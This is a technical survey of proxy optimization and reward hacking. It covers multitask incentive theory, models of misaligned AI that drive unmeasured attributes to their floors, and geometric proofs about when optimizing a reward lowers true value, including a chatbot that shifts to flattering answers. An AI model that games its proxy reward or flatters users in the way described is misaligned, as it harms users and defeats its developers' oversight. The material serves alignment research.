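*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. One ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

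In the model, a teacher spends effort t₁ on tested skills and t₂ on untested ones. The school pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance, which is t₁ plus some noise. A larger α means more optimization pressure. The best α for the school and the teacher together is

α = (B₁ − d · B₂) / (1 + r · σ² · c).

B₁ and B₂ are the school's benefits from one more unit of each kind of effort, and d is the amount of untested effort that one more unit of tested effort displaces. In the denominator, r is the teacher's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the noise, and c is the increase in α needed to get one more unit of tested effort.

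Suppose an extra hour of either kind of teaching is worth $20 to the school, and the test is perfectly accurate. If an hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus is $10 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. The bonus falls even with a perfectly accurate test because the test does not measure the other teaching. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, d is negative and the best bonus is more than $20 an hour.

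Proposition 1 of the paper gives a case where even a tiny bonus does serious harm. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix. If the homeowner adds any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed and the job is worthless.

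This sudden collapse depends on the contractor being completely indifferent between the tasks. A contractor who takes some pride in careful work would give up only part of that care for a small bonus, as in the teacher example. The more robust conclusion is that the right strength of incentive for one task depends on how well the employer can measure the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees, who own their stores, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned stores typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the store's equipment or reputation loses part of the store's future value, while a manager would bear none of that loss, so strong short-term incentives are less dangerous when given to franchisees.

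Employers can also divide work by how easy it is to measure. In the paper's model of job design, it is best to give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hardest to another, with weak ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes his work as moving from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view in which firms make extensive use of instruments other than money.

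### A model with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an AI agent that optimizes only what its designers wrote down. Their model has five parts:

- The state of the world consists of L attributes, s₁ to s_L, all of which people value.
- The true objective V is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, restricts which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so more of anything uses up resources.
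- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.
- The proxy U depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them.

The agent changes the state continuously, never exceeding the limit, until U is as high as it can get. The route is otherwise unrestricted. Optimization pressure is the distance travelled along the route, and the baseline is V's starting value.

The main example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure and diversity takes a lot of work to measure, so the designers use ad revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

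Suppose that the floors are zero, the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and the two attributes in each pair stay equal as the agent moves resources from one pair to the other.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy U | True objective V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 6.40 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.40 | 3.00 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
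| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while V rises to 20 and then falls well below its baseline of 18.8. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.14 while V falls by 1.86. The error X is the negative of the sum of diversity and well-being, so it grows only because the agent reduces them.

A second example, with two attributes, shows how unequal these trades can be. A student has two hours to divide between a subject that is on the exam and one that is not. Knowledge of each subject, s₁ for the examined one and s₂ for the other, is the logarithm of the hours spent on it, so the limit is exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ≤ 2. V is s₁ + s₂, the proxy is s₁, and the floor is −10, which corresponds to about a sixth of a second of study.

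| Hours on the exam subject | Hours on the other subject | Proxy U | True objective V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 1.63 | −1.00 | −0.51 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 | −3.92 |
| Almost 2 | Almost 0 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

After the peak, the proxy gains only 0.69 while V loses 9.31. If the floor were −100, V would fall by another 90 and the proxy would rise by another 0.00002. Someone who watched only the proxy would see almost no change during most of V's decline.

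### Left-out attributes end at their floor

Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell states that if the agent's path converges to a state, every attribute the proxy leaves out has its minimum possible value in that state.

The proof assumes the opposite and finds a contradiction. Suppose a left-out attribute is still above its floor in the final state.

1. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy does not change, because it does not depend on this attribute.
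2. The change frees some resources, because C increases with every attribute.
3. Use them to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. The new state is within the limit and has a higher proxy score.

The agent could therefore still raise the proxy, so the original state was not the final one.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) quotes an earlier, informal version of this argument by Stuart Russell, who wrote that an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Neth also points out that the proof doesn't depend on the assumption that V increases with every attribute. It therefore also covers a proxy that was merely correlated with what people want. If people care only about x and the agent optimizes y, the agent drives x to its minimum, whatever their initial correlation.

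The conclusion depends on the second step, in which lowering any left-out attribute frees something the agent can use to raise the proxy. This is plausible when the attributes compete for a fixed number of hours or places on a screen. It fails if the attributes support each other, for example if users who are better off also click on more ads. An agent would then have a reason to keep well-being above its floor, even though the proxy leaves it out.

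Theorem 1 also doesn't show that the final state is bad. In one of Neth's examples, x + y can't exceed 5, V is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Driving x to its floor then maximizes V, because each unit of resources produces twice as much value when spent on y as when spent on x.

### When V can fall to any level

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually does harm. The condition is that, ignoring the floors, the set of states within the resource limit that have a V of at least u is compact for every level u. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend infinitely far in any direction. Someone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually either exceed the limit or push V below u.

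According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every left-out attribute, V ends at or below u when the floor of that attribute is low enough.

Compactness is sufficient because it guarantees that, for any level u, some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with a V of at least u. If the floor on a left-out attribute is low enough, lowering that attribute from this state and using the freed resources to raise an included one gives a higher proxy score than any feasible state with a V of at least u can have. An agent whose proxy score keeps approaching the maximum must eventually stay above the highest score possible with a V of at least u, so its V stays below u.

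The study example meets the condition. The limit keeps each attribute below ln 2 (about 0.69). If V is at least u, each attribute must be above u − ln 2, because the other contributes less than ln 2. The set is therefore bounded, and it includes its boundary because V and C are continuous. The final V is less than ln 2 above the floor, so any floor below u − ln 2 makes the final V less than u.

Neth's example, where V = x + 2y, does not meet the condition. Lowering x by one unit and raising y by one unit stays within the limit and increases V, and this step can be repeated indefinitely. But failing the condition doesn't make every proxy safe. If the proxy were x instead of y, each unit moved from y to x would lower V by one, and V would fall until y reached its lower bound.

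The recommender example also falls outside the theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the conditions. The sum of squares increases when an attribute goes below zero, so making diversity negative would use resources instead of freeing them. V therefore stops at 14.1 however low the floors are.

Neth has two objections to the theorem as an account of how proxies fail. The first is that real floors may not be low enough. Suppose 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20, the floors are zero, V is x + y and the proxy is x. The compactness condition holds, and the agent ends with V at about 4.25. That is lower than the initial V of 6 if both attributes started at 3, but higher than the initial V of 4 if both started at 2.

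The second objection is that the condition excludes any V with a lower limit, so whether V falls "without limit" in this model depends on the scale used to measure it. In the study example, V could be the product of the hours spent on the two subjects instead of the sum of their logarithms. The ranking of states would be the same, but V would go from 0.6 to 1 to 0.00009 and could never fall below zero. The condition would then fail, even though the student does the same thing and ends up just as ignorant of the second subject.

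Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which depends only on the ranking of states. It requires that some left-out attribute is above its floor at the start, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. By Theorem 1, complete optimization of the proxy then ends in a state worse than the start. The recommender meets this condition because, with diversity at zero, even the best split among the other three attributes can't raise V above 17.3, which is below its starting value of 18.8.

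Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it is used to prove, since Theorem 1 supplies the only missing step. But it replaces a question about an infinite set of states with one that people can sometimes answer. For example, a university department might be confident that no number of publications would make up for research with no significance at all.

### Sensitivity and the location of the peak

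These theorems describe the end of the path. To find where V peaks, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the gain in V from spending one more small unit of resources on that attribute. Moving a small amount r of resources from attribute k to attribute j changes V by about

r · (sensitivity of j − sensitivity of k).

V therefore rises as long as the attributes in the proxy have a higher sensitivity than those losing resources. When V is concave and C is convex, as in both examples, an attribute's sensitivity falls as the attribute grows, so each trade brings the sensitivities closer together. V peaks when they are equal, and further trades lower it.

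In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). It starts at 0.167 for ad revenue and engagement quality and at 0.078 for diversity and well-being, and it is 0.1 for all four at the peak. In the study example, the sensitivity is 1 divided by the hours spent on the subject. It is 1 for both subjects at the peak, but at the end it is 0.5 for the exam subject and about 22,000 for the other, which is why the last moments of study were worth so much more than the proxy gained from them.

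Whether V rises at first depends on the starting point. If the recommender already favored ad revenue and engagement quality, with each at 6, their sensitivities would be lower than those of diversity and well-being, and V would fall from the first step. A period in which the proxy and V improve together is evidence that people had neglected the attributes in the proxy, but it does not show how long the improvement will last.

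Diminishing returns also help explain when Theorem 2 applies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition holds if sensitivities never increase and eventually approach zero as attributes grow, V and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and increasing any attribute always raises C by at least some fixed amount per unit. These assumptions are not necessary. The study example meets the condition but violates the last assumption, because reducing an already tiny amount of study frees almost no time.

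### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell test several changes to the model, assuming that V is concave and C is convex.

The simplest solution is to forbid the agent from affecting any left-out attribute. The designers give it a proxy equal to V with the left-out attributes frozen at their starting values. U and V are then the same along every permitted path, so overoptimization is impossible.

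This guarantee may be of little use. In the recommender example, the starting state uses all the available resources, and ad revenue and engagement quality are already equal, so the agent can't raise V above its starting value of 18.8. If revenue had started at 1 and engagement quality at 4.12, the agent could have raised V from 17.9 to 18.8 by making them equal. The agent must also avoid side effects on unlisted attributes, which the paper acknowledges is difficult.

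Another approach is to let people replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee any gain in the true objective, because between two checks the agent might greatly reduce community well-being for a tiny increase in ad revenue. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch the agent off immediately, which yields zero gain.

The paper therefore adds the assumption that the agent lowers a left-out attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy. Theorem 3 then shows that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small move that raises the proxy also raises V. People can chain such moves together by updating the proxy before each guarantee stops holding, but only if the agent moves slowly compared with the time between updates.

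The process can stop before it reaches the best state. With a proxy of two attributes, the guarantee ends when the three highest sensitivities are equal. Suppose the recommender takes all the resources it needs from diversity and none from well-being. Revenue, engagement quality and diversity then all end up at about 4.43 while well-being stays at 6.40, and V is 19.7 instead of 20.

Combining regular updates with frozen attributes removes this shortfall. At each step, the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. In the recommender example, the agent first trades ad revenue against diversity until both are 5, which raises V to 19.4. It then does the same with engagement quality and well-being, which raises V to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, this method approaches the best possible state.

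Neth objects that the proof requires people to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state the agent reaches. People who could measure all of that would have little need for a proxy. The original difficulty was that some attributes are too hard to measure, and the proof removes it by assuming that people can measure each of them when its turn comes.

Neth suggests a more modest rule, which is to optimize the best available proxy until V starts to fall and then look for a better one. People following this rule need to know only whether V is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult to tell, because the harm may appear late or have a cause other than the optimization. In the study example, a teacher who stepped in when the proxy reached 0.50 would find V at −0.55, but one who waited until the proxy reached 0.69 would find V at about −4 or far lower.

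### Every attribute with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the missing attributes to the proxy is not enough if the proxy gives them the wrong relative importance. They study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about, and states on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Their Theorem 6.1 states that, when the attributes are bounded, optimizing some such proxy drives V to η or below exactly when the frontier contains a state with a V of at most η.

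Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy expensive ingredients to make a few good meals or cheap ones to make many bad meals. Even a proxy that increases with both measures can lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction.

In the recommender example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others ends with a V of 12.8, worse than the 14.1 reached by the proxy that left out two attributes. If ad revenue has only twice the weight of the others, V ends at 18.9, slightly above the baseline. The theorem shows that harmful weights exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish how likely training is to produce them.

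### AI agents and limited evaluation

The multitask model extends to AI agents under five assumptions:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions.
- Evaluators score only some of them.
- The agent responds to its evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- Tools interact, so each new tool adds more dimensions of quality than the one before.

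Let wᵢ be the developer's weight on dimension i and rᵢ the evaluation's weight on it. Let λ be the share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation. The rest comes from preferences that training has given it, which in this model match the developer's. A distortion index compares the agent's weight on a dimension with the developer's. For a dimension that evaluators score, it is

Dᵢ = (λ · rᵢ + (1 − λ) · wᵢ) / wᵢ,

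and for one that they do not score, it is 1 − λ. If the index is the same for every dimension, the agent divides its effort as the developer would want. Otherwise, dimensions with a low index get too little.

Suppose a research assistant's reports have two equally important dimensions, accuracy and originality, and evaluators score only accuracy. With λ = 0.8 and weights of 1, the index is 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for originality. If the quality of each dimension grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the assistant spends 4% of its effort on originality instead of half. Total quality is then 17% below the maximum possible with the same effort.

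This neglect follows from the first four assumptions, as long as effort on one dimension does not improve another. If checking sources also gave the assistant original ideas, the loss would be smaller. Developers could in principle use the index to predict which dimensions are at risk, but they would first have to list the dimensions and estimate λ. They would also have to assume that the preferences from training are the right ones.

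The fifth assumption is needed for the further conclusion that evaluators cover a shrinking share of quality as agents gain tools. An agent with 10 tools has 45 possible pairs of tools, and one with 100 tools has 4,950. If developers can run four tests per tool, and each test covers one pair, they cover 89% of the pairs for the agent with 10 tools and 8% for the agent with 100. To keep coverage from falling, the number of tests would have to grow with the square of the number of tools.

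The share covered need not shrink like this if most pairs of tools never interact in a way that matters, or if one test can check many pairs at once. Evaluators could also score the finished work as a whole. A single score causes the neglect described here only if some dimensions of the work don't affect it, or affect it with the wrong weights. Reducing many dimensions to one number doesn't cause neglect by itself, because V is also a single number and an agent that optimized it would neglect nothing.

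## Geometric proofs about reward in reinforcement learning

In the models of left-out attributes, harm comes from limited resources. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit because an agent has limited time to divide among the things it can do. This limit has an exact geometric form, which explains how V can rise and then fall even if the proxy leaves nothing out.

### Policies as points in a polytope

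At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position in a warehouse, and chooses an action, such as turning left. It then gets a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. Here U and V are each a list of rewards, one for every pair of state and action.

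The occupancy measure η of a policy records how often the agent takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A policy's total reward is the sum of each entry of η times the reward for that state-action pair, so it is linear in η for every reward function. η also determines the policy in each state the agent visits, where the probability of an action is that action's share of the state's total.

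The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, like a triangle or a cube. On each face, the agent never takes some action in some state. At each corner, the agent chooses its actions without randomness. With 10 states and 4 actions, the polytope has 30 dimensions and up to about a million corners. Finding the best policy for a reward means finding the point in the polytope that is farthest in the direction set by that reward.

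### The angle between two rewards

Two different lists of rewards can express the same goal. For example, adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's total by the same amount. Karwowski and colleagues remove such differences by projecting each list onto the directions in which the polytope extends. The projected angle between two lists U and V is the angle between their projections, MU and MV.

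The angle is zero exactly when U and V rank all policies in the same order. At any larger angle, they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, which makes the proxy "hackable". *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of rewards are close to 90 degrees apart, so even a 60-degree angle reflects more agreement than chance would produce.

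The projected angle belongs to a family of distances that *STARC* (2023) defines. These distances give upper and lower bounds on how much of the true objective someone could lose by optimizing the proxy.

### Why V rises and then falls

Suppose a chatbot can give a flattering answer, a helpful one or an empty one. The proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0, while their true values are 0.2, 1 and 0. There is only one state, so the chatbot's policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope is a triangle. The projected lists are MU = (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) and MV = (−0.2, 0.6, −0.4), which are 60 degrees apart. Without the projection, the angle would be about 40 degrees.

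Karwowski and colleagues study steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The chatbot starts by giving each kind of answer a third of the time.

| Point on the path | Flattering | Helpful | Empty | Proxy U | True objective V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| First face | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

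Inside the polytope, moving in the direction of MU raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between MU and MV is below 90 degrees, this also raises V, because each unit of movement increases V by the length of MV times the cosine of the angle. In the example, flattering and helpful answers both replace empty ones, and both changes raise V.

At the first face, the chatbot has no empty answers left to replace, so it can raise the proxy only by giving more flattering answers and fewer helpful ones. In general, when the path reaches a face, it turns and follows the component of MU along that face. The new direction can be more than 90 degrees from MV, in which case V falls.

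A turn does not always lower V. If the true values were 1, 0 and 0.2, the angle to the proxy would still be 60 degrees, but V would rise from 0.40 to 0.56 and then to 1. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, V rose and then fell in about a fifth of cases.

Whether V falls also depends on the shape of the polytope. V can fall along a face only if the angle between U and V is larger than the angle between MU and the line perpendicular to the face. In the example, the path meets the face almost head-on, so the second angle is about 11 degrees and little of MU lies along the face.

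Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of movement never increases along a path of steepest ascent. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. The polytope is convex and would contain that line, so steepest ascent would have taken it instead. The path's direction therefore moves further from MU with each turn, which explains why V is more likely to fall under greater optimization pressure.

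### A rule for when to stop

Someone who sees only the proxy can't tell whether V will rise or fall after a turn. But if they know that the projected angle between U and V is at most θ, they can tell when a fall becomes possible. Let A and B be two policies. By Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues, some true objective within the angle θ of the proxy is lower at B than at A exactly when

(U(B) − U(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MU‖.

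The left side is the proxy's gain per unit of movement from A to B. Dividing it by the length ‖MU‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the movement and MU. The angle between the movement and MV can be up to θ larger, so V can fall when that first angle plus θ exceeds 90 degrees. The paper states the theorem for θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. At 180 degrees, for example, the true objective could fall whenever the proxy rises, even though sin θ is zero.

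The rule is to stop before the first step whose proxy gain per unit is below sin θ · ‖MU‖. In the chatbot example, ‖MU‖ is 0.75, so with θ = 60 degrees the threshold is 0.65. The proxy gains 0.75 per unit on the first segment and 0.14 on the second. Training therefore stops at the first face, where V peaks at 0.56.

The pseudocode for this rule has its inequality reversed in both the preprint and the published version. Its loop continues while the gain is at most the threshold, when it should continue while the gain is at least that. Code copied from it would leave the chatbot at its starting policy, with V at 0.40. The inequality is correct in the theorem and the written description.

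### The worst case over possible true objectives

The stopping rule chooses a point on one path. Karwowski and colleagues also search the whole polytope for the policy with the best worst-case performance over all possible true objectives V within θ of the proxy U. They scale each V so that MV is as long as MU.

For improvement over the starting policy, the worst case has a simple form. Split the movement from the start into a distance p parallel to MU and a distance q perpendicular to it. The smallest possible change in V is

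‖MU‖ · (cos θ · p − sin θ · q).

This function increases with movement along the proxy and decreases with sideways movement. It is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. In the chatbot example, the best policy is again the one at the first face, with a guaranteed rise of 0.16.

Contrary to another claim in the paper, the stopping rule does not always find the point on its path with the best worst case. Suppose that four actions have proxy scores of 2, 0, −0.5 and −1, the agent starts by choosing them equally often, and θ is 40 degrees. The rule stops after the second segment, where the guaranteed rise in V is 1.01, but continuing to the end would guarantee a rise of 1.04. The third segment would lower some possible true objectives, but not the one that had gained least up to that point. The rule still guarantees that V never falls along the way.

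The bound by Liu and colleagues on policies kept close to a starting model has the same geometry. If distances are weighted by how often the starting policy takes each action in each state, the correlation between U and V is the cosine of the angle between them. The rise in the proxy is how far the policy moves parallel to the proxy, and √(χ² − g²) is how far it moves perpendicular to it.

This also shows how loose the earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues is. At the first face in the chatbot example, it guarantees a rise in V of only 0.08, half the true worst-case rise. When the correlation is close to zero, the rise it guarantees, in standard deviations of V, is at most about half the correlation times √χ², while the exact worst-case rise can be twice as large.

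Liu and colleagues also consider true objectives that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars in a traffic simulation. This restriction excludes many unrealistic objectives from the worst case, and people can see from the weights of the worst remaining objective which feature the policy neglects.

### What stopping early gives up

A rule that is safe for every possible true objective will often stop too soon for the actual one. If the true values of the chatbot's answers were 1, 0 and 0.2, stopping at the first face would leave V at 0.56 when it could have reached 1. In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the average loss ranged from about 10% to 44%, depending on the environment.

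They also propose a limit on this loss. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the limit is the polytope's diameter minus cos θ times the distance between the starting and final policies. The proof assumes that V keeps rising at the rate cos θ, which is true only until the first turn. In the chatbot example, the loss at the first face is 0.59, below the limit of 1.21. But at the end of the path the loss is 1.07, above the limit of 1.01, so the stated result is false for paths that turn.

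A developer who can get more information about V doesn't have to stop permanently. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller bound on the angle, whenever the rule would stop optimization. Suppose that at the first face the developer learns that flattering answers deserve a score of about 0.4 and helpful ones 1. The new proxy is within 15 degrees of the true objective. Steepest ascent now turns toward helpful answers, the rule allows it to continue, and V reaches 1.

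### Getting a bound on the angle

The stopping rule protects V only if the bound on the angle is correct. In the chatbot example, any bound from 11 to 90 degrees stops training at the first face, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate. But with a bound of 10 degrees, the threshold falls to 0.13, training continues to the end, and V drops to 0.20. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from expensive expert judgements of V.

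A high correlation between U and V under the starting policy does not guarantee a small projected angle. Suppose the chatbot initially gives 1% flattering, 49% helpful and 50% empty answers. The correlation is then 0.98, which would correspond to an angle of about 12 degrees, but the projected angle is still 60 degrees. The correlation hardly reflects flattering answers because they are rare, while the projected angle gives all three kinds of answer equal weight. The χ² penalty partly makes up for this because it is larger for policies that make rare answers common.

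A commenter on a summary by Karwowski and colleagues objects that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy were within some small ε of V for every policy, the policy that maximizes the proxy would fall at most 2ε short of the best achievable V. The commenter argues, as Kosoy does, that real proxies fail in unfamiliar circumstances. The geometry can represent this failure as a large angle, but bounding that angle is a serious practical problem because a developer must know how the proxy behaves in circumstances that may never have occurred.

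### When a small angle is not enough

Even a small angle can allow a large loss if the polytope is nearly flat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent spends 15 steps on average in an ordinary state with reward 0, passes through an unpleasant state with reward −1, reaches a valuable state with reward 20, and returns to the ordinary state. It can also choose to stay in the unpleasant state.

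Completing the cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.12 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the unpleasant state a reward of 1.5, because people value it as a step toward something better. Under the proxy, staying there forever earns 1.5 per step and completing the cycle earns 1.26, so an agent that optimizes the proxy stays, and V averages −1, the lowest possible value. Yet the angle between the two rewards, measured on how often the agent visits each state, is only about 6 degrees.

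The polytope is flat because no policy can spend more than one step in 17 in the valuable state. Its top edge, which runs from the best policy to the worst, is almost perpendicular to both rewards, so tilting the reward slightly changes which end scores higher. A correct bound on the angle would still help, because the proxy rises along this edge at about 1% of its maximum rate and the stopping rule requires at least 11% to continue.

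Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning rewards treat means as ends. For example, if someone chooses vegetables over ice cream for their health, a learning system might conclude that they prefer the taste of vegetables. If people compare single steps with future benefits in mind, the standard method learns a state's long-term value instead of its immediate reward.

### Paths that training takes

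Steepest ascent in the polytope is a simplified model of training. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses a training method that follows a different path through the same polytope. With a single state, this method weights each action's starting probability by exp(τU), where τ grows during training. The resulting policies are also optimal under a KL penalty with β = 1/τ.

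From the same uniform start, the chatbot's V now rises to only 0.48, at a proxy score of 0.85, and then falls smoothly to 0.20. It peaks while 8% of the answers are still empty, because the method starts replacing helpful answers with flattering ones before it has removed all the empty ones. Theorem 1 still applies, since it compares any two policies regardless of the path between them. If the developer checks the proxy's gain after each small step, the rule again stops at the peak of V.

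Another commenter on the summary by Karwowski and colleagues doubts that language-model training resembles ascent in the polytope at all. The path training takes can matter as much as the location of the proxy's maximum, and a second line of theory is directly about that path.

### Harmless and helpful errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. They consider a model that answers one prompt and computes the probability of each answer from a number called a logit. If the answers have unrelated features, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

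π(y) · (U(y) − average U),

where π(y) is the current probability of y. An answer therefore gains influence quickly only if it is already fairly common and scores above the current average. Shang and colleagues use this to classify errors in the proxy:

| Error in the proxy | Usual effect on V |
|---|---|
| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the initial average | Little or none, unless it is the best answer |
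| A very rare answer gets the wrong score | Negligible for a limited training time |
| A mediocre answer gets a low score | Can make V rise faster |
| A common bad answer gets a middling score | Can make V rise more slowly |
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Can leave V low in the end |

The third row is the most surprising. Suppose the best answer has a true value of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a value of 0.8 and a probability of 90%, and a bad one has a value of −1 and a probability of 9%. The average value is 0.64. If developers train on the true values, the mediocre answer's logit rises 40 times as fast as the best answer's, so the model concentrates on the mediocre answer and is slow to shift away from it.

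If the proxy instead scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer's logit falls and the best answer's logit rises more than five times as fast as before. This error speeds up learning even though the proxy and the true objective are 55 degrees apart, almost as far as in the flattering chatbot example. Both rewards give the highest score to the same answer, and the error only makes a competing answer less likely during training.

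Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough. With the true reward, the time needed to approach the highest V grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), where p is the initial probability of the best answer. With the low score for the mediocre answer, it grows no faster than 1/p. Making the best answer a million times rarer increases the ratio between these two rates by a factor of only about three.

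The second row of the table is less reassuring than it may seem. The proof holds whatever score a rare answer has, but only if the answer is exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theorems in which rare, overrated outputs dominate under unlimited optimization pressure.

Similarity between answers can turn a helpful error into a harmful one. If the mediocre answer is very similar to the best one, such as a proof that lacks only its last step, training that makes the mediocre answer less likely also holds back the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that V can then stay below its maximum forever, although training on the true reward would have approached that maximum. Their proofs also assume exact gradients and a simple model, while real training estimates gradients from samples and handles many prompts.

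They tested one practical consequence on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by asking it to follow two instructions in each answer. One reward gave half credit for each instruction followed, and the other gave credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one. In that case, the all-or-nothing reward taught it both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of instructions, half credit taught both and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the better proxy depended on what the model could already do.

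## Proofs about how much a proxy must convey

Stopping rules and penalties limit how far an agent optimizes a proxy. Without them, the proxy would have to be safe no matter how hard the agent optimized it. Some theorems concern whether an imperfect proxy can ever be that safe, and others concern how much information about the true objective it would need.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy U and a true objective V "hackable" if some policy A has a higher V than policy B but a lower U. If no such pair exists, a policy change that raises U never lowers V.

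Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where V is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while V ranks them the other way.

The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and V. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on V.

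Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers every environment with finitely many states and actions in which all states are reachable. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy obtained by a sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Then U and V are hackable unless they rank all the available policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem still applies when only policies with nearly the highest proxy score, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered, because those sets also contain open sets.

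The core of the proof is that two linear functions disagree along some direction unless one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from a constant. A policy's total reward is linear in its occupancy measure. Let u and v be the projected lists of rewards for U and V, each scaled to length 1, and move the occupancy measure in the direction d = u − v. The two totals, on this scale, change at the rates

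u · d = 1 − u · v and v · d = u · v − 1.

Here u · v is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards. It is below 1 unless they point the same way, so a step in this direction raises U and lowers V. An open set contains a small step of this kind, and the policies at its two ends form a hackable pair.

For the flattering chatbot, a step along d from its uniform start adds 6 percentage points of flattering answers, removing 4 points of helpful ones and 2 points of empty ones. This step raises U by 0.028 and lowers V by the same amount. Steepest ascent from the same start would raise V at first, so the existence of a harmful step doesn't mean an optimizer will take it.

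### Finitely many policies

If only finitely many policies are available, the small step may not lead to one of them. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that every V then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to V. Gradually changing V into −V produces such a proxy at the point where the ranking of policies first changes, because a strict preference has become a tie but none has reversed.

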